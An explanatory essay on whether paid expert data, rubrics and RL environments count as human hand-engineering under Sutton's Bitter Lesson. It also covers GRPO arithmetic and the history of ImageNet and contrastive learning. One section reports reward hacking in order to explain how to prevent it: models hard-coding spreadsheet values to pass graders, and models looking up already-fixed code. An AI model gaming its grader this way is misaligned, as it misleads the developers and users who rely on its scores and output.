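# Expert data and training environments: does AI progress by scaling depend on human hand-engineering?

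## How expert work enters the training of a language model

Language models generate text by predicting it one fragment at a time, and newer ones also operate software. Most of their general knowledge comes from text that people wrote for other purposes. AI laboratories also pay doctors, lawyers, bankers, programmers and other professionals to create training material. The questions, example answers, demonstrations, ratings and marking schemes they produce are called expert data. They also create the contents of simulated workplaces.

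This practice seems to conflict with a well-known view of how AI advances. In a 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Rich Sutton argued that general methods which use growing computation beat methods built on human knowledge of the domain. If experts must write the tasks, it is unclear whether progress still comes from scale, meaning larger models, more data and more computation.

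Some observers say that expert data is a form of hand-engineering. The main evidence for this view comes from Kourabi and Patel's *RL Environments and RL for Science* (2026), which reports that developers must build most tasks for the newest kind of training from scratch, often with a great deal of labour. Kourabi and Patel themselves, however, credit the recent gains to growing computation. Others regard expert work as an ordinary input that money buys, like chips or electricity. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at laboratories and their suppliers for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, treat it roughly this way and note that laboratories still spend far more on computation. A third view is that experts specify goals and leave the model to find the solutions. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek took this view in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its report on a reasoning model of the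 same name: "we simply provide it with the right incentives".

A single purchased task can fit all of these descriptions, but each description leads to different predictions. If the gains are hand-engineering, models should improve mainly on the kinds of work that experts covered, with little transfer to tasks unlike those used in training. If expert work is an ordinary input, laboratories should be able to buy more of it as budgets grow, or replace it with something cheaper. If experts only set goals, more computation on the same tasks should keep improving the models, and the models should find methods that no expert wrote down.

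### Pretraining, imitation and reinforcement

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token, or fragment, in a large body of text. An algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to improve these predictions. DeepSeek trained its base model on 14.8 trillion tokens from web pages and e-books. Expert knowledge enters at this stage mostly through work that experts happened to publish.

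Supervised fine-tuning conventionally comes next. It trains the model to imitate example answers or successful attempts. If a lawyer writes a good reply to a client's question, fine-tuning makes the model more likely to produce such a reply. One drawback is that the method needs a finished answer for every example. Another, identified by DeepSeek's researchers, is that people who write out solutions often omit the checking and backtracking that produced them, so the model has no examples of those steps to imitate.

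In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and an update to the weights makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The model doesn't need to be shown solutions. DeepSeek tested how far RL alone could go by training DeepSeek-R1-Zero without supervised fine-tuning. A program with simple rules compared the final answers to mathematics problems with known answers, ran code against prepared tests, and added a reward for using the required format. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

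That result is good evidence for the "goals, not solutions" answer, but the same report describes its limits. The pretraining text already contained a lot of mathematics and code, so the base model could produce plausible solutions for RL to select from. R1-Zero's answers were also hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English, so DeepSeek collected thousands of example conversations for the finished R1 model and brought back fine-tuning as one of several training stages. DeepSeek used human annotation and kept RL short for tasks where it couldn't score answers reliably, including many writing tasks.

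Experts contribute different things at different stages. According to Kourabi and Patel, contractors for the laboratories design tasks, write expected solutions, specify how to reward an answer, and sometimes grade the model's work themselves.

| What experts produce | What it consists of | Where it enters training |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | A worked answer or finished piece of work | Supervised fine-tuning, as something to imitate |
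| Preference ratings | A judgement about which of two answers is better | RL, usually through a reward model: a second model that learns to predict the ratings |
| Questions with checkable answers | A problem with a known result or a set of tests | RL with verifiable rewards: scores that a program computes by checking the outcome |
| Rubrics | Written criteria, often weighted, for an open-ended answer | RL, with another model usually applying the criteria |
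| Environments | The actions open to the model, and the files, software or simulated application that respond | RL, and fine-tuning on the attempts that succeed |

An environment can be used to train a model or to test a finished one. Suppliers often do not know how a laboratory uses their product, although an employee of one supplier told Barber and Denain that requests for training outnumber requests for tests by perhaps 10 or 20 to one. Models also produced some of the data in the table. For R1's preference data, DeepSeek had one of its own earlier models generate and compare the answers, and kept 66,000 pairs. Training data that models or programs generate, including tasks and environments, is called synthetic data.

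### One spreadsheet task, from brief to weight update

Laboratories keep most of their commercial tasks private, so the fullest account of how experts build a task comes from a published test. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) describes 480 tasks that bankers, consultants and lawyers wrote for Mercor, a company that recruits experts for AI work. One of the shortest requires the model to calculate a financial ratio from office files.

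The work began with a project scenario drawn from the experts' own careers. A team of experts spent five to ten days carrying out the project in roles such as partner and analyst, with one expert playing the customer. They emailed each other, did research, and produced spreadsheets, reports and slide decks. These emails and files became the contents of the simulated office. Each office holds an average of 166 files, which the model can reach through nine applications, including mail, chat, a calendar and spreadsheets. Experts supply the contents and workflows of an environment like this, while software engineers generally build the software that runs it.

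Next an expert wrote the instruction, which together with the grader makes up a task. The model must report the price-to-earnings ratio of the company with the stock ticker KVUE, to two decimal places, using the share price from a valuation workbook in the files and the earnings per share from the annual accounts of a stated date. The model still has to find the files, read the right cells and do the division, but the expert has already chosen which two figures to use, and that choice is part of an analyst's skill. An expert who means only to state a goal can still put some of their method into the task.

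The expert wrote a rubric for the grader, made up of statements that are either true or false of the answer. Each task had between one and ten statements, with an average of about four. A calculation with one result needs very few. The expert also wrote a reference answer and marked it by hand against the rubric to check that a correct answer would pass. While drafting their tasks, experts ran leading models on them and revised the wording based on the answers. Other experts who had not seen the tasks then solved a fifth of them from scratch and found a minor fault in 10% of that sample.

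Similar work goes directly to laboratories. El Chmouri (2025) reported in *OpenAI looks to replace the drudgery of junior bankers' workload* that more than 100 former investment bankers were writing prompts and building Excel models for OpenAI. A reviewer commented on each piece, and the banker fixed the faults before the work went into OpenAI's systems. OpenAI also asked contractors for files from past jobs, each paired with the manager's original request, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents*, which relays a report by WIRED. Each pair provides most of a task, with the request as the instruction and the finished file as the reference.

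Mercor's tasks are used only to score models. In *EnterpriseBench Corecraft*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) show how similarly constructed tasks can train one. Their employer, the data company Surge AI, built a simulated retailer of computer parts, with customers, orders and support tickets, and trained a model on 1,000 expert-written tasks from it. The model made 16 complete attempts (also called rollouts or trajectories) at each task, with a separate copy of the retailer's systems for each attempt. A second model then judged each final response against the expert's rubric, and the score was the share of criteria met. An algorithm used those scores to compute the change to the first model's weights.

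A program can grade spreadsheet work. In *Spreadsheet-RL*, Chi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model inside real Microsoft Excel. One simple task was to copy a value from one sheet to another if an entry on both sheets matched. The model found the same street address on both sheets, looked up the value, 15100, wrote it into the empty cell, saved the file and reopened it to check. The grader recalculates the edited workbook and compares the target cells with those in a reference workbook. An attempt scores 1 if every target cell matches and 0 otherwise. Training took 60 steps, each with 16 attempts at each of 64 tasks, or 1,024 attempts per step, so a single task contributes very little to the changes in the model's weights.

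Chi and colleagues collected questions and replies from an Excel help forum and had coding models build the reference workbooks, so they hired no experts to write these tasks. The training step works the same way whoever wrote the reference, which gives some support to the view that expert labour is a replaceable input. But the forum's users had already supplied realistic problems and, in many threads, the solutions. Most office work leaves no such public record. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) observes that real office work is proprietary and that human demonstrations do not scale across hundreds of occupations, so the model's developers turned to software that generates office tasks.

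### How scores become a change in the weights

Both spreadsheet training and the retailer simulation used group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that DeepSeek researchers introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An older method, proximal policy optimisation, trains a second network of similar size to estimate how well the model ought to do, and rewards it for doing better. GRPO drops the second network. It compares several attempts at the same task with one another:

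advantage = (score of the attempt − mean score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

Suppose a model tries the price-to-earnings task four times and gets it right once, so the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The successful attempt has an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.433, or about +1.73, and each failure has an advantage of −0.25 ÷ 0.433, or about −0.58. The update then makes the tokens in the successful attempt more likely and those in the failures less likely, with limits on how much one step can change the model.

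Every token in an attempt carries the same advantage. If a successful attempt opened three irrelevant files on its way to the answer, the update reinforces opening them too, and the useful steps separate from the useless ones only over many attempts. With pass-or-fail scores, the advantage of a success equals the square root of the number of failures divided by the number of successes, so one success in 16 attempts gets about +3.87. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) warns that when a model reaches the right number by a wrong route once, the update pushes it very strongly towards that route. Some variants reduce this effect by not dividing by the standard deviation.

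If all four attempts fail, the mean is 0, every score equals the mean, and every advantage is zero. The advantages are also zero if all four succeed. Under pass-or-fail grading, an algorithm that learns by comparing attempts therefore learns nothing from a task with a pass rate (the share of a model's attempts that succeed) of 0% or 100%. The training system in *DAPO* (2025) discards groups of attempts that all fail or all succeed, and keeps sampling until it has filled the batch with tasks that produced both outcomes.

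How often a group of attempts is useful depends on the pass rate p and the number of attempts n, because the chance of at least one success and one failure is 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ. With eight attempts, this chance is at least 83% for any pass rate between 20% and 80%, the range that *DRIFT* (2026) treats as medium difficulty. Outside that range it falls quickly, and compensating takes more attempts and therefore more computation. At a pass rate of 2%, a group of 16 attempts has only about a 28% chance of containing a success, while a group of 64 has about a 73% chance. At 0.1%, even a group of 64 has only a 6% chance. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) calculates the expected number of attempts needed to see both outcomes as 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1, which is 3 at a pass rate of 50%, about 50 at 2%, and about 1,000 at 0.1%.

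Experts must therefore match tasks to the ability of the particular model. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a minimum pass rate of 2% to 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. A task the model never passes is useless at that stage and may be impossible, though a second expert can rule that out by solving it without seeing the answer. One interviewee suggested discarding a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. As a model improves, some tasks can become too easy, while others that were too hard can become useful, so the curriculum (the choice and order of training tasks) matters as well as the number of tasks.

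When a task is too hard for the model, experts can write a demonstration for fine-tuning, which needs only one good example. They can also write a rubric that gives partial credit, because GRPO needs unequal scores but not complete success. For example, if a rubric has four criteria and four attempts meet two, one, one and none of them, every attempt fails the task, but their advantages are about +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, and the model can learn from the difference.

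### Reward hacking

These calculations all assume that a high score means the model did what the task was meant to require. Reward hacking is earning a high score without doing so. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes two overlapping sources. One is a faulty scoring rule. If a grader compares only the calculated values in a workbook, a model can type in a number where the user needed a formula, and the answer will be wrong as soon as the inputs change. The other is an environment that gives the model access to too much. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees described models that, when asked to fix a bug, could look up later versions of the code in which a programmer had already fixed it.

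GRPO reinforces a shortcut that passes the grader exactly as it reinforces a correct solution. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for R1's reasoning tasks because it had seen models exploit them during long training runs, and Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently ranked resistance to reward hacking first among the qualities of a good environment. An expert who writes a grader has to describe the right result and also anticipate wrong ways of passing. A model that makes thousands of attempts will try more of these than the expert thought of, so closing the gaps takes many rounds of revision.

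## What the bitter lesson says about human-written tasks and graders

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) does not discuss tasks or graders for language models. Its examples come from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, so readers who apply its warning to expert data must extend it themselves.

### The argument of the essay

Sutton started from the price of computation, which has fallen exponentially for decades. He observed that most researchers still work as if the amount available to them were fixed, in which case adding human knowledge would be one of the few ways to get better results. But far more computation becomes available in slightly more time than a typical research project takes, and methods that can use it overtake the others. In Wei and Chung's *Stanford CS25*, a 2024 lecture, the OpenAI researcher Hyung Won Chung said the same money buys about ten times more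 computation every five years.

Sutton then observed that AI researchers have often tried to build their own knowledge into their systems. This always helps in the short term and satisfies the researchers, he wrote, but in the long run the gains level off and the built-in knowledge even hinders further progress. The breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach of scaling up computation through search and learning. Search means trying out many possibilities, such as sequences of moves, before choosing one. Learning means adjusting a system using data or experience. Sutton knew of no other methods that seem to keep improving however much computation they get.

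Sutton concluded that researchers should build in only the methods that let a system make discoveries, not what people have already discovered. He thinks the world is too complicated for anyone to write its contents into a program.

Speech recognition is the most useful of Sutton's cases for thinking about expert data. In a 1970s competition sponsored by DARPA, the US defence research agency, some entrants used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Statistical methods that did much more computation beat them. Deep learning later did better still, with even less built-in knowledge and with huge training sets. People had to transcribe much of the speech in such training sets, yet Sutton counted deep learning as a victory for computation. So he can't have meant that a method goes against the lesson whenever people make its data.

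Sutton conceded in the essay that using human knowledge and using computation "need not run counter to each other", but he wrote that in practice they tend to. His reasons were that researchers who spend time on one have less for the other, that they become committed to their approach, and that built-in knowledge complicates a method so that it makes worse use of computation. The last reason applies poorly to expert-written tasks, because a laboratory can add a thousand legal tasks without changing the learning algorithm. Competition for time and money is a more serious worry.

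Michael Nielsen, a scientist from outside the field who wrote notes on the essay, thought the history was less clear-cut than Sutton suggested. Sutton's chess example is Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a 1997 match. Nielsen called it a hybrid. It examined about 200 million positions a second, but it evaluated them with roughly 8,000 features, many of which encoded expert knowledge of chess. For example, a pawn in front of a rook normally blocks it, but if the pawn could capture an enemy pawn, Deep Blue gave the rook about half the value of an open line. Its builders considered this rule critical in one game of the match.

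He also objected that "ultimately" doesn't specify when. A laboratory deciding what to buy this year learns little from being told that general methods win in the end. Nielsen guessed, admitting he had no evidence, that a purely self-taught program running on 1997 computers would have lost badly to Deep Blue. He also passed on a suggestion from Danilo Rezende, a researcher at DeepMind, that the lesson applies more where knowledge of the domain is weak or hard to express mathematically. If Rezende is right, the lesson should apply strongly to law and medicine, where nobody has managed to write professional judgement down as a set of rules. But in these fields, a program also can't easily check whether an answer is good.

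### Objectives and solutions in Go

People can help a learning system by giving it an objective, which defines success, or a solution, which fixes some part of the answer or of the steps that lead to it. An objective is a test that any successful attempt passes, including one that the test's author never imagined. *Reward is enough*, a 2021 paper by Silver, Sutton and two colleagues, gives the example of a kitchen robot whose only reward is cleanliness. The robot would need a wide variety of abilities to keep a real kitchen clean, although nobody had listed them.

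Someone who writes a test has mostly specified an objective if a model could earn full marks by a method the writer hadn't thought of and could also do better than the writer.

DeepMind's Go programs show the difference. AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best players in 2016, began with human solutions. One of its neural networks first learned to predict strong players' moves in recorded games, then improved by playing against versions of itself, with the result of each game as the reward.

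AlphaZero's developers left out the recorded games. They supplied the rules, which determine the legal moves and the winner, and a network with random weights. In each position, the program searched through possible continuations, using the network to suggest moves and estimate who would win. Training then adjusted the network to predict the moves the search had preferred and the actual result of the game. As the network improved, so did the search, which produced better games to learn from.

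In *Richard Sutton* (2025), an interview with the essay's author, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (not the Patel who wrote with Kourabi) remarked that AlphaZero would beat AlphaGo every time. Sutton replied that the improvement came from leaving out human knowledge. The two programs also had different architectures, as Patel pointed out, so the comparison doesn't isolate that cause. But AlphaZero's play is good evidence that an objective alone can lead to solutions nobody supplied. According to Silver and Sutton's *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), it found strategies that changed how people play chess and Go. Sutton, who plays chess, told Patel he was impressed by how patiently the program gives up pieces for a better position.

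Even AlphaZero needed some human input, since people invented the games it played. An expert who writes a grader for office work supplies the same kind of input, but one grader supports less training than the rules of Go do. A program can apply those rules with very little compute, and every game supplies new positions to learn from. Self-play also keeps the difficulty right, because the opponent improves whenever the learner does. A spreadsheet task has a fixed difficulty, and someone has to replace it once the model always passes.

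### How much of the solution each input contains

The table lists the inputs that people give to AI systems, from nearly complete solutions at the top to bare objectives at the bottom.

| Human input | What people decide | What the system still has to find |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-coded features | The concepts for judging a situation, and often their weights | Which action scores best on those concepts |
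| Demonstrations | A complete answer or series of actions | How to do the same in new cases |
| Step-by-step rewards | Which intermediate steps are good | A sequence of such steps that reaches the end |
| Rubrics | The properties of a good answer, and sometimes its contents | The route, the arrangement and whatever the criteria leave open |
| Outcome tests | The result that a correct attempt produces | The whole route to the result |
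| Real-world results | Which measured consequence matters | The route, and also what a good answer looks like |

The order is only approximate, because much depends on how someone writes each task. Software tests can be so specific that only one design passes. A rubric with the single criterion "the ratio is correct to two decimal places" is effectively an outcome test. The instructions can also contain part of the solution, as in Mercor's price-to-earnings task.

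Preference ratings are hard to place in the table because an expert who picks the better of two answers supplies no solution, yet Silver and Sutton argued that such ratings limit how well a model can perform. They called this human prejudgement because the expert decides whether an action is good before anyone has seen its consequences. A model that learns from these decisions can't discover a strategy that the expert fails to appreciate. They proposed using grounded rewards instead, which come from the environment after the action. For a system that teaches Spanish, they suggested the pupil's exam results. People write and mark the exam, so a grounded reward can still involve plenty of human judgement. It is still grounded because it measures the teaching's effect on the pupil.

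### A medical rubric

Rubrics are the hardest inputs to classify. For example, a doctor might write a rubric for grading answers to a parent who asks what to do about a two-month-old baby with a temperature of 38.5°C. The rubric might give 10 points for telling the parent to have the baby examined urgently, 5 for explaining that fever at this age can mean a serious infection, and 3 for listing warning signs such as poor feeding. An answer that omitted only the warning signs would score 15 out of 18.

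These criteria are nearly the doctor's own answer split into parts, so by that standard the rubric is a solution. A model can get full marks by including every part, and it gets nothing for a useful point that the doctor forgot.

However, the rubric is usually given only to the grader, not to the model. Training can reinforce the advice to seek an urgent examination only if some of the model's answers already include it, so most of the medical knowledge has to come from pretraining, as with R1-Zero's mathematics. With a demonstration, by contrast, the model trains directly on the doctor's words. The model also has no rubric when a real parent asks the question, so to answer well it must have learned from many cases which considerations matter in which circumstances.

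That defence doesn't remove the ceiling set by what experts know. In 1980 a good specialist's rubric for stomach ulcers would have given points for reducing acid and avoiding stress but none for antibiotics, so a model trained against it would have gained nothing by suggesting them. Doctors later found that a bacterium causes many ulcers and that antibiotics can cure them. Silver and Sutton made a similar point about physics, that a system learning only from the human thinking of a given period would have inherited that period's mistakes.

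Grounded rewards would remove this ceiling. Silver and Sutton proposed that a health assistant could learn from a user's resting heart rate, sleep, or reports of pain. That seems workable for everyday fitness advice but not for advice about a feverish baby, because the outcome depends on much besides the advice and no responsible person would let a model try bad advice to learn from the result. Even harmless medical claims can take very long to check. Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (2025), gave the example of a new diet, which takes a moment to propose and years to test.

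So a rubric of this kind contains much of the solution, probably more than a software test does, and the doctors' knowledge limits what a model can learn from it. The limit matters little while models make mistakes that any competent doctor would catch, but it would matter much more if a laboratory wanted a model to improve on current medicine. A rubric can also combine criteria that supply content, such as "recommends an urgent examination", with criteria that set an objective many different answers could meet, such as "a parent could tell from this answer when to call an ambulance".

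### What Sutton has said about language models

Sutton has twice discussed at some length whether language models fit the bitter lesson. He told Patel in 2025 that they clearly use massive computation and also incorporate lots of human knowledge. He expected systems that learn from experience to overtake them, which would make language models another example of an approach that relied on human knowledge and lost.

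Patel asked why developers couldn't start with a language model and add learning from experience afterwards. Sutton agreed that this isn't a bad idea in principle, but maintained that it has always turned out badly in practice. He speculated that people get locked into the approach that uses human knowledge. "Always" is too strong, judging by his own paper with Silver from a few months earlier, which cites AlphaProof, DeepMind's theorem-proving program, as an early success of learning from experience. AlphaProof began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by human mathematicians and then generated a hundred million more. The human starting point evidently didn't prevent it from making good use of computation.

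Sutton also complained to Patel that language models lack a goal. In his view, predicting the next token can't count as one because it doesn't change the world. When Patel brought up models that solve Olympiad mathematics, Sutton accepted that they can have the goal of finding a proof. But he thought mathematics was a special case, because the consequences of actions in the physical world have to be learned from experience and can't be calculated from assumptions. A simulated office falls between mathematics and the physical world. The software responds to what the model does, but the simulated colleagues and customers behave only as the builders arranged.

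Silver and Sutton did leave people a role in setting goals. They sketched a system in which a user asks for something broad, such as better fitness, and a neural network turns the request into a reward that combines heart rate, sleep and steps walked. The system then corrects the reward over time based on how satisfied the user is, so a little human data would direct a large amount of learning. They also approvingly quoted DeepSeek's remark about providing the right incentives.

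In Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast conversation *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton called language models both a positive and a negative example of the lesson. Training on the internet allowed enormous scaling with computation, but the internet is finite, and dependence on human knowledge eventually holds a system back. When one host suggested that the lesson was about scaling with computation "rather than scaling with data", Sutton changed "data" to human input. The change matters for expert tasks because a company that must hire more lawyers for every improvement in legal work is scaling with human input, even if the lawyers write no solutions.

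Sutton spoke more warmly of human knowledge in 2026 than his essay might suggest, saying that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends". Javed, his former student, didn't object to pretraining or the training that follows it. He mainly objected that models stop learning once people start to use them, though he also saw people as the bottleneck in synthetic data, because somebody has to decide which data are good. The two had founded a company, Oak Lab, to build systems that learn continually, so they have a commercial interest in the shortcomings of the current method.

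Sutton's authority can't settle this question, because he described the bitter lesson to Patel as an empirical observation about 70 years of history that doesn't have to hold for the next 70.

### The case for people as designers of incentives

Several researchers who accept the bitter lesson still think people will have a lasting role in choosing what models should learn to do. Part of the reasoning comes from Chung's lecture. He said that a method with a lot of built-in structure starts well when computation is scarce but then levels off, while a method with less structure starts badly and later overtakes it. But a method with even less structure might not work at all on today's computers. The best amount of structure to add therefore depends on how much computation is available, and researchers should remove structure as computation grows.

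One of Chung's examples was BERT, a 2018 language model designed without the ability to generate text. This design made it easier to do well on the classification tests researchers then cared about, but it was of little use for the general systems that came later. Chung thought researchers are good at adding structure but bad at removing it, because usually only additions get them a published paper.

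Chung was talking mainly about model design. If we extend his reasoning to expert tasks, they are an acceptable shortcut until models can find useful goals and check their own work. The danger would be that a laboratory keeps paying for tasks, and for the staff and suppliers they require, after a more general method has become possible.

Wei emphasized checking more. Some problems, such as sudoku, are much easier to verify than to solve, and Wei proposed as a "verifier's law" that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He named five properties that make a task verifiable: people agree on what a good solution is, checking a solution takes seconds, many solutions can be checked at once, the result closely tracks the solution's real quality, and the check can rank solutions by how good they are. He considered being able to verify solutions equivalent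 to being able to build an RL environment.

On this view, experts contribute by making tasks easier to verify. Once an expert has done the laborious work of solving a mathematics problem, marking answers to it is trivial, and the model can attempt it thousands of times. Rubrics do the same for open-ended answers, but less successfully. A grader can quickly apply the rubric for the feverish baby to many answers at once and score each on a scale of points. But doctors may disagree about the criteria, and an answer can earn the points while being confusing or wrong in some other way.

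Wei's evidence for the law is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks that researchers have proposed, and that these are easy to verify. This evidence is weaker than it seems because his sample includes few tasks that are hard to verify. As Wei acknowledged, a benchmark that is hard to verify would have trouble becoming popular.

In *The Second Half* (2025), Shunyu Yao wrote that RL "finally generalizes" because a single recipe now handles software engineering, creative writing, Olympiad mathematics, using a computer by mouse and keyboard, and long-form question answering. He predicted that AI research would therefore shift from solving problems to defining them, and that evaluation would become more important than training. If one recipe really works everywhere, the people who define the problems are supplying objectives, just as the rules of Go do.

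This defence answers the charge that experts write the solutions, at least for tasks with good outcome tests, but it doesn't answer Sutton's worry about scaling with human input. Even if experts wrote only objectives, laboratories might still need a new batch of tasks for every occupation and every advance in the models' ability. Yao's argument concerns the kind of work people will do, but the amount could be small or enormous.

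### Three tests for "just scaling"

The claim that expert data is just another form of scaling is about quantities, so evidence can support or undermine it. Three tests of it seem fair.

One test is whether money buys more of the input. A laboratory with twice the budget should be able to get about twice as many useful tasks, without running out of qualified people or raising their pay too much. This is the easiest test to pass, and it rules out little, since IBM could presumably have paid more chess players to suggest features for Deep Blue.

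Returns must also continue over orders of magnitude. If a laboratory goes from 1,000 tasks to 2,000 and its model improves, the laboratory has learned almost nothing about what 100,000 tasks would do. It needs results at 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000, and a gain that doesn't dwindle with each tenfold increase. In his half of the Stanford lecture, Wei recommended a smaller version of this check, which is to train on half the data as well as all of it and see whether the second half made any difference. In RL, training on more tasks usually takes more computation too, so an experiment has to hold one of them fixed to show which produced the gain.

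The most demanding test is whether human effort per unit of capability falls as computation grows. Benchmark points are a poor unit because going from 80% to 90% may be much harder than going from 50% to 60%, so it's better to measure the effort needed to reach a fixed score. Suppose a model needs tasks that took lawyers 1,000 hours to create in order to score 60% on a test of legal work. If a laboratory with ten times the computation needs only 400 hours of lawyers' time to reach the same score, the extra computation has replaced 600 hours of human effort. AlphaZero passes easily, since its developers could make it stronger with more computation and the same few rules.

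Expert data could pass the tests of money and returns and still fail this one, if laboratories kept buying tasks and their models kept improving but each new skill took as many hours of expert work as the last.

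## A historical precedent: how computer vision moved beyond hand-labelled images

Computer vision, the branch of AI that deals with images, once relied heavily on people paid to label pictures. Sutton listed it among his examples of computation outperforming human design, since learned features had replaced hand-designed ones. But the networks that learned those features needed more than a million images that people had sorted by hand. Over the next decade researchers found cheaper substitutes for most of that labour, so vision is a rare case where we can see what happened to human input as computation grew.

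### ImageNet and the 2012 contest

ImageNet was the largest of the hand-labelled collections. Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) took its categories from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning and arranges the groups in a hierarchy, with "husky" under "working dog" and "working dog" under "dog". They searched for each category's names on several image search engines, in English and four other languages, and collected an average of more than 10,000 candidate pictures per category. Only about a tenth of image search results at the time showed the right thing, so people had to check the candidates.

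The checkers worked through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They read a definition and marked the pictures that contained the object. Because they made mistakes and disagreed, several people voted on each picture, and harder categories needed more votes. At least ten people voted on a first sample from every category, and the researchers used these votes to calculate how far to trust later ones. Two votes in favour and none against meant a 97% chance that a picture showed a cat, but only an 83% chance that it showed a Burmese cat. When other people checked 80 categories, 99.7% of the images were correct.

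The 2009 version of ImageNet had 3.2 million images in 5,247 categories. By 2010, about 49,000 workers in 167 countries had filtered over 160 million candidate images, and the collection was growing toward 14 million. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) calls annotation harder than the other two steps in building such a dataset, choosing categories and finding pictures. The annual contest of the same name used only 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million training images. People who say they trained a model "on ImageNet" usually mean this subset, as *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) points out.

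In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won the ImageNet contest. Its five best guesses missed the correct label for about 15% of the test images, compared with about 26% for the runner-up. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012) reports that the network had 60 million adjustable weights and ran on graphics processors, which made training much faster.

AlexNet needed hand labelling, a large dataset and fast chips to win, and we can't tell from the contest how much each contributed. The other entrants had the same labelled images, so labels alone can't explain the win. The type of network can't explain it either, because it dated from the 1980s. Fast chips allowed AlexNet to be large enough to make use of a million images. A network that size would have memorised a much smaller set, and even with the full set its builders needed a new technique to limit memorisation.

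### Labels that nobody was paid to write

Five years later, chips were far more powerful and networks far larger, but most researchers still trained on the same million or so images. Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, pointed out this mismatch and tested the effect of a much larger dataset. Human input had failed to keep up with computation, which is the kind of mismatch one would expect from Sutton's argument.

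JFT-300M is an internal Google collection of 300 million images in 18,291 categories. An algorithm assigned the labels using text from the web, links between pages and feedback from users. About 20% of the labels were wrong. For example, the algorithm confused tortoises with tortoise-shell glasses. A network trained first on JFT and then on ImageNet reached 79.2% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 77.5% for the same network trained on ImageNet alone.

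That is a small gain from 250 times as many images. Results were more encouraging for finding objects within pictures, where each tenfold increase in images improved performance by roughly the same amount. Larger networks also gained more from the extra data. Noisy labels thus continued to bring gains as the data grew by orders of magnitude, but those gains required a great deal of extra data and computation.

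Hashtags provided even more labels. In *Exploring the Limits of Weakly Supervised Pretraining* (2018), researchers trained networks to predict the hashtags on up to 3.5 billion public Instagram pictures. People add hashtags to make their pictures searchable, so the tags often describe something visible (*Revisiting Weakly Supervised Pre-Training of Visual Perception Models*, 2022). But some, like #repost, have nothing to do with the picture, and almost nobody tags everything in it. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) reports that the hashtag models improved accuracy by over 5% after further training on ImageNet, and that one of them took 19 GPU-years to train. Researchers still used human categories to guide the training, as one set of about 1,500 hashtags consisted of names for ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

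Models could also produce the labels. *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification* (2019) used a network trained on ImageNet's paid labels to label a much larger set of pictures, numbering in the millions, and then trained a second network on both sets. This method reached 86.4% accuracy on ImageNet with JFT's pictures, without using their original labels, and 86.2% with public photographs from Flickr.

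### The contrastive objective

Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) went further in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, doing nearly all of the training without labels. Their method, SimCLR, makes two altered copies of every picture by randomly cropping it, changing its colours and blurring it. A network converts each copy into a vector, or list of numbers. Training moves the vectors for copies of the same picture closer together and those for different pictures further apart.

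Take a batch of two photographs, one of a dog and one of a teapot, which gives four altered copies. For the first dog copy, the correct match is the second dog copy, and both teapot copies are wrong. The algorithm measures how similar each vector is to that of the first dog copy, on a scale from −1 to 1, and computes

loss = −ln [exp(similarity to the match ÷ τ) ÷ sum of exp(similarity ÷ τ) over all the other copies]

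where τ, the temperature, controls how sharply the loss distinguishes between similarities. If the similarities are 0.8 for the other dog copy and 0.2 and 0.1 for the teapots, and τ is 0.5, the three exponentials are about 4.95, 1.49 and 1.22. The correct match has 65% of the total, so the loss is 0.44. If training raises the first similarity to 0.9 and lowers the other two to 0, the share rises to 75% and the loss falls to 0.29. The algorithm does the same for each of the four copies and averages the losses.

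Telling a dog from a teapot is easy, so researchers use large batches to make the matching task harder. In a batch of 8,192 photographs, each copy has one correct match and 16,382 wrong ones. MoCo, a related method that Facebook researchers had published a few months earlier, got many wrong matches with less computation by keeping a queue of vectors from recent batches.

Without labels, the network has to learn features that survive the cropping and recolouring, and these turn out to be useful for recognising objects. With cropping alone, a network could match two pieces of a photograph just by comparing their colours, so Chen and colleagues distorted the colours as well. Stronger colour distortion raised SimCLR's accuracy from 59.6% to 63.2% in one experiment, while a network trained with labels got slightly worse. Researchers no longer supplied labels, but they still had to judge which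 changes to a picture leave its meaning intact.

To measure what SimCLR had learned, Chen and colleagues froze the network and used ImageNet's labels to train a single layer on top. It reached 76.5% accuracy, matching a standard network trained with labels throughout, although SimCLR's network was wider. They also fine-tuned the whole network on just 1% of the labels. Its top five predictions then included the right answer 85.8% of the time, a better result than AlexNet achieved with all the labels.

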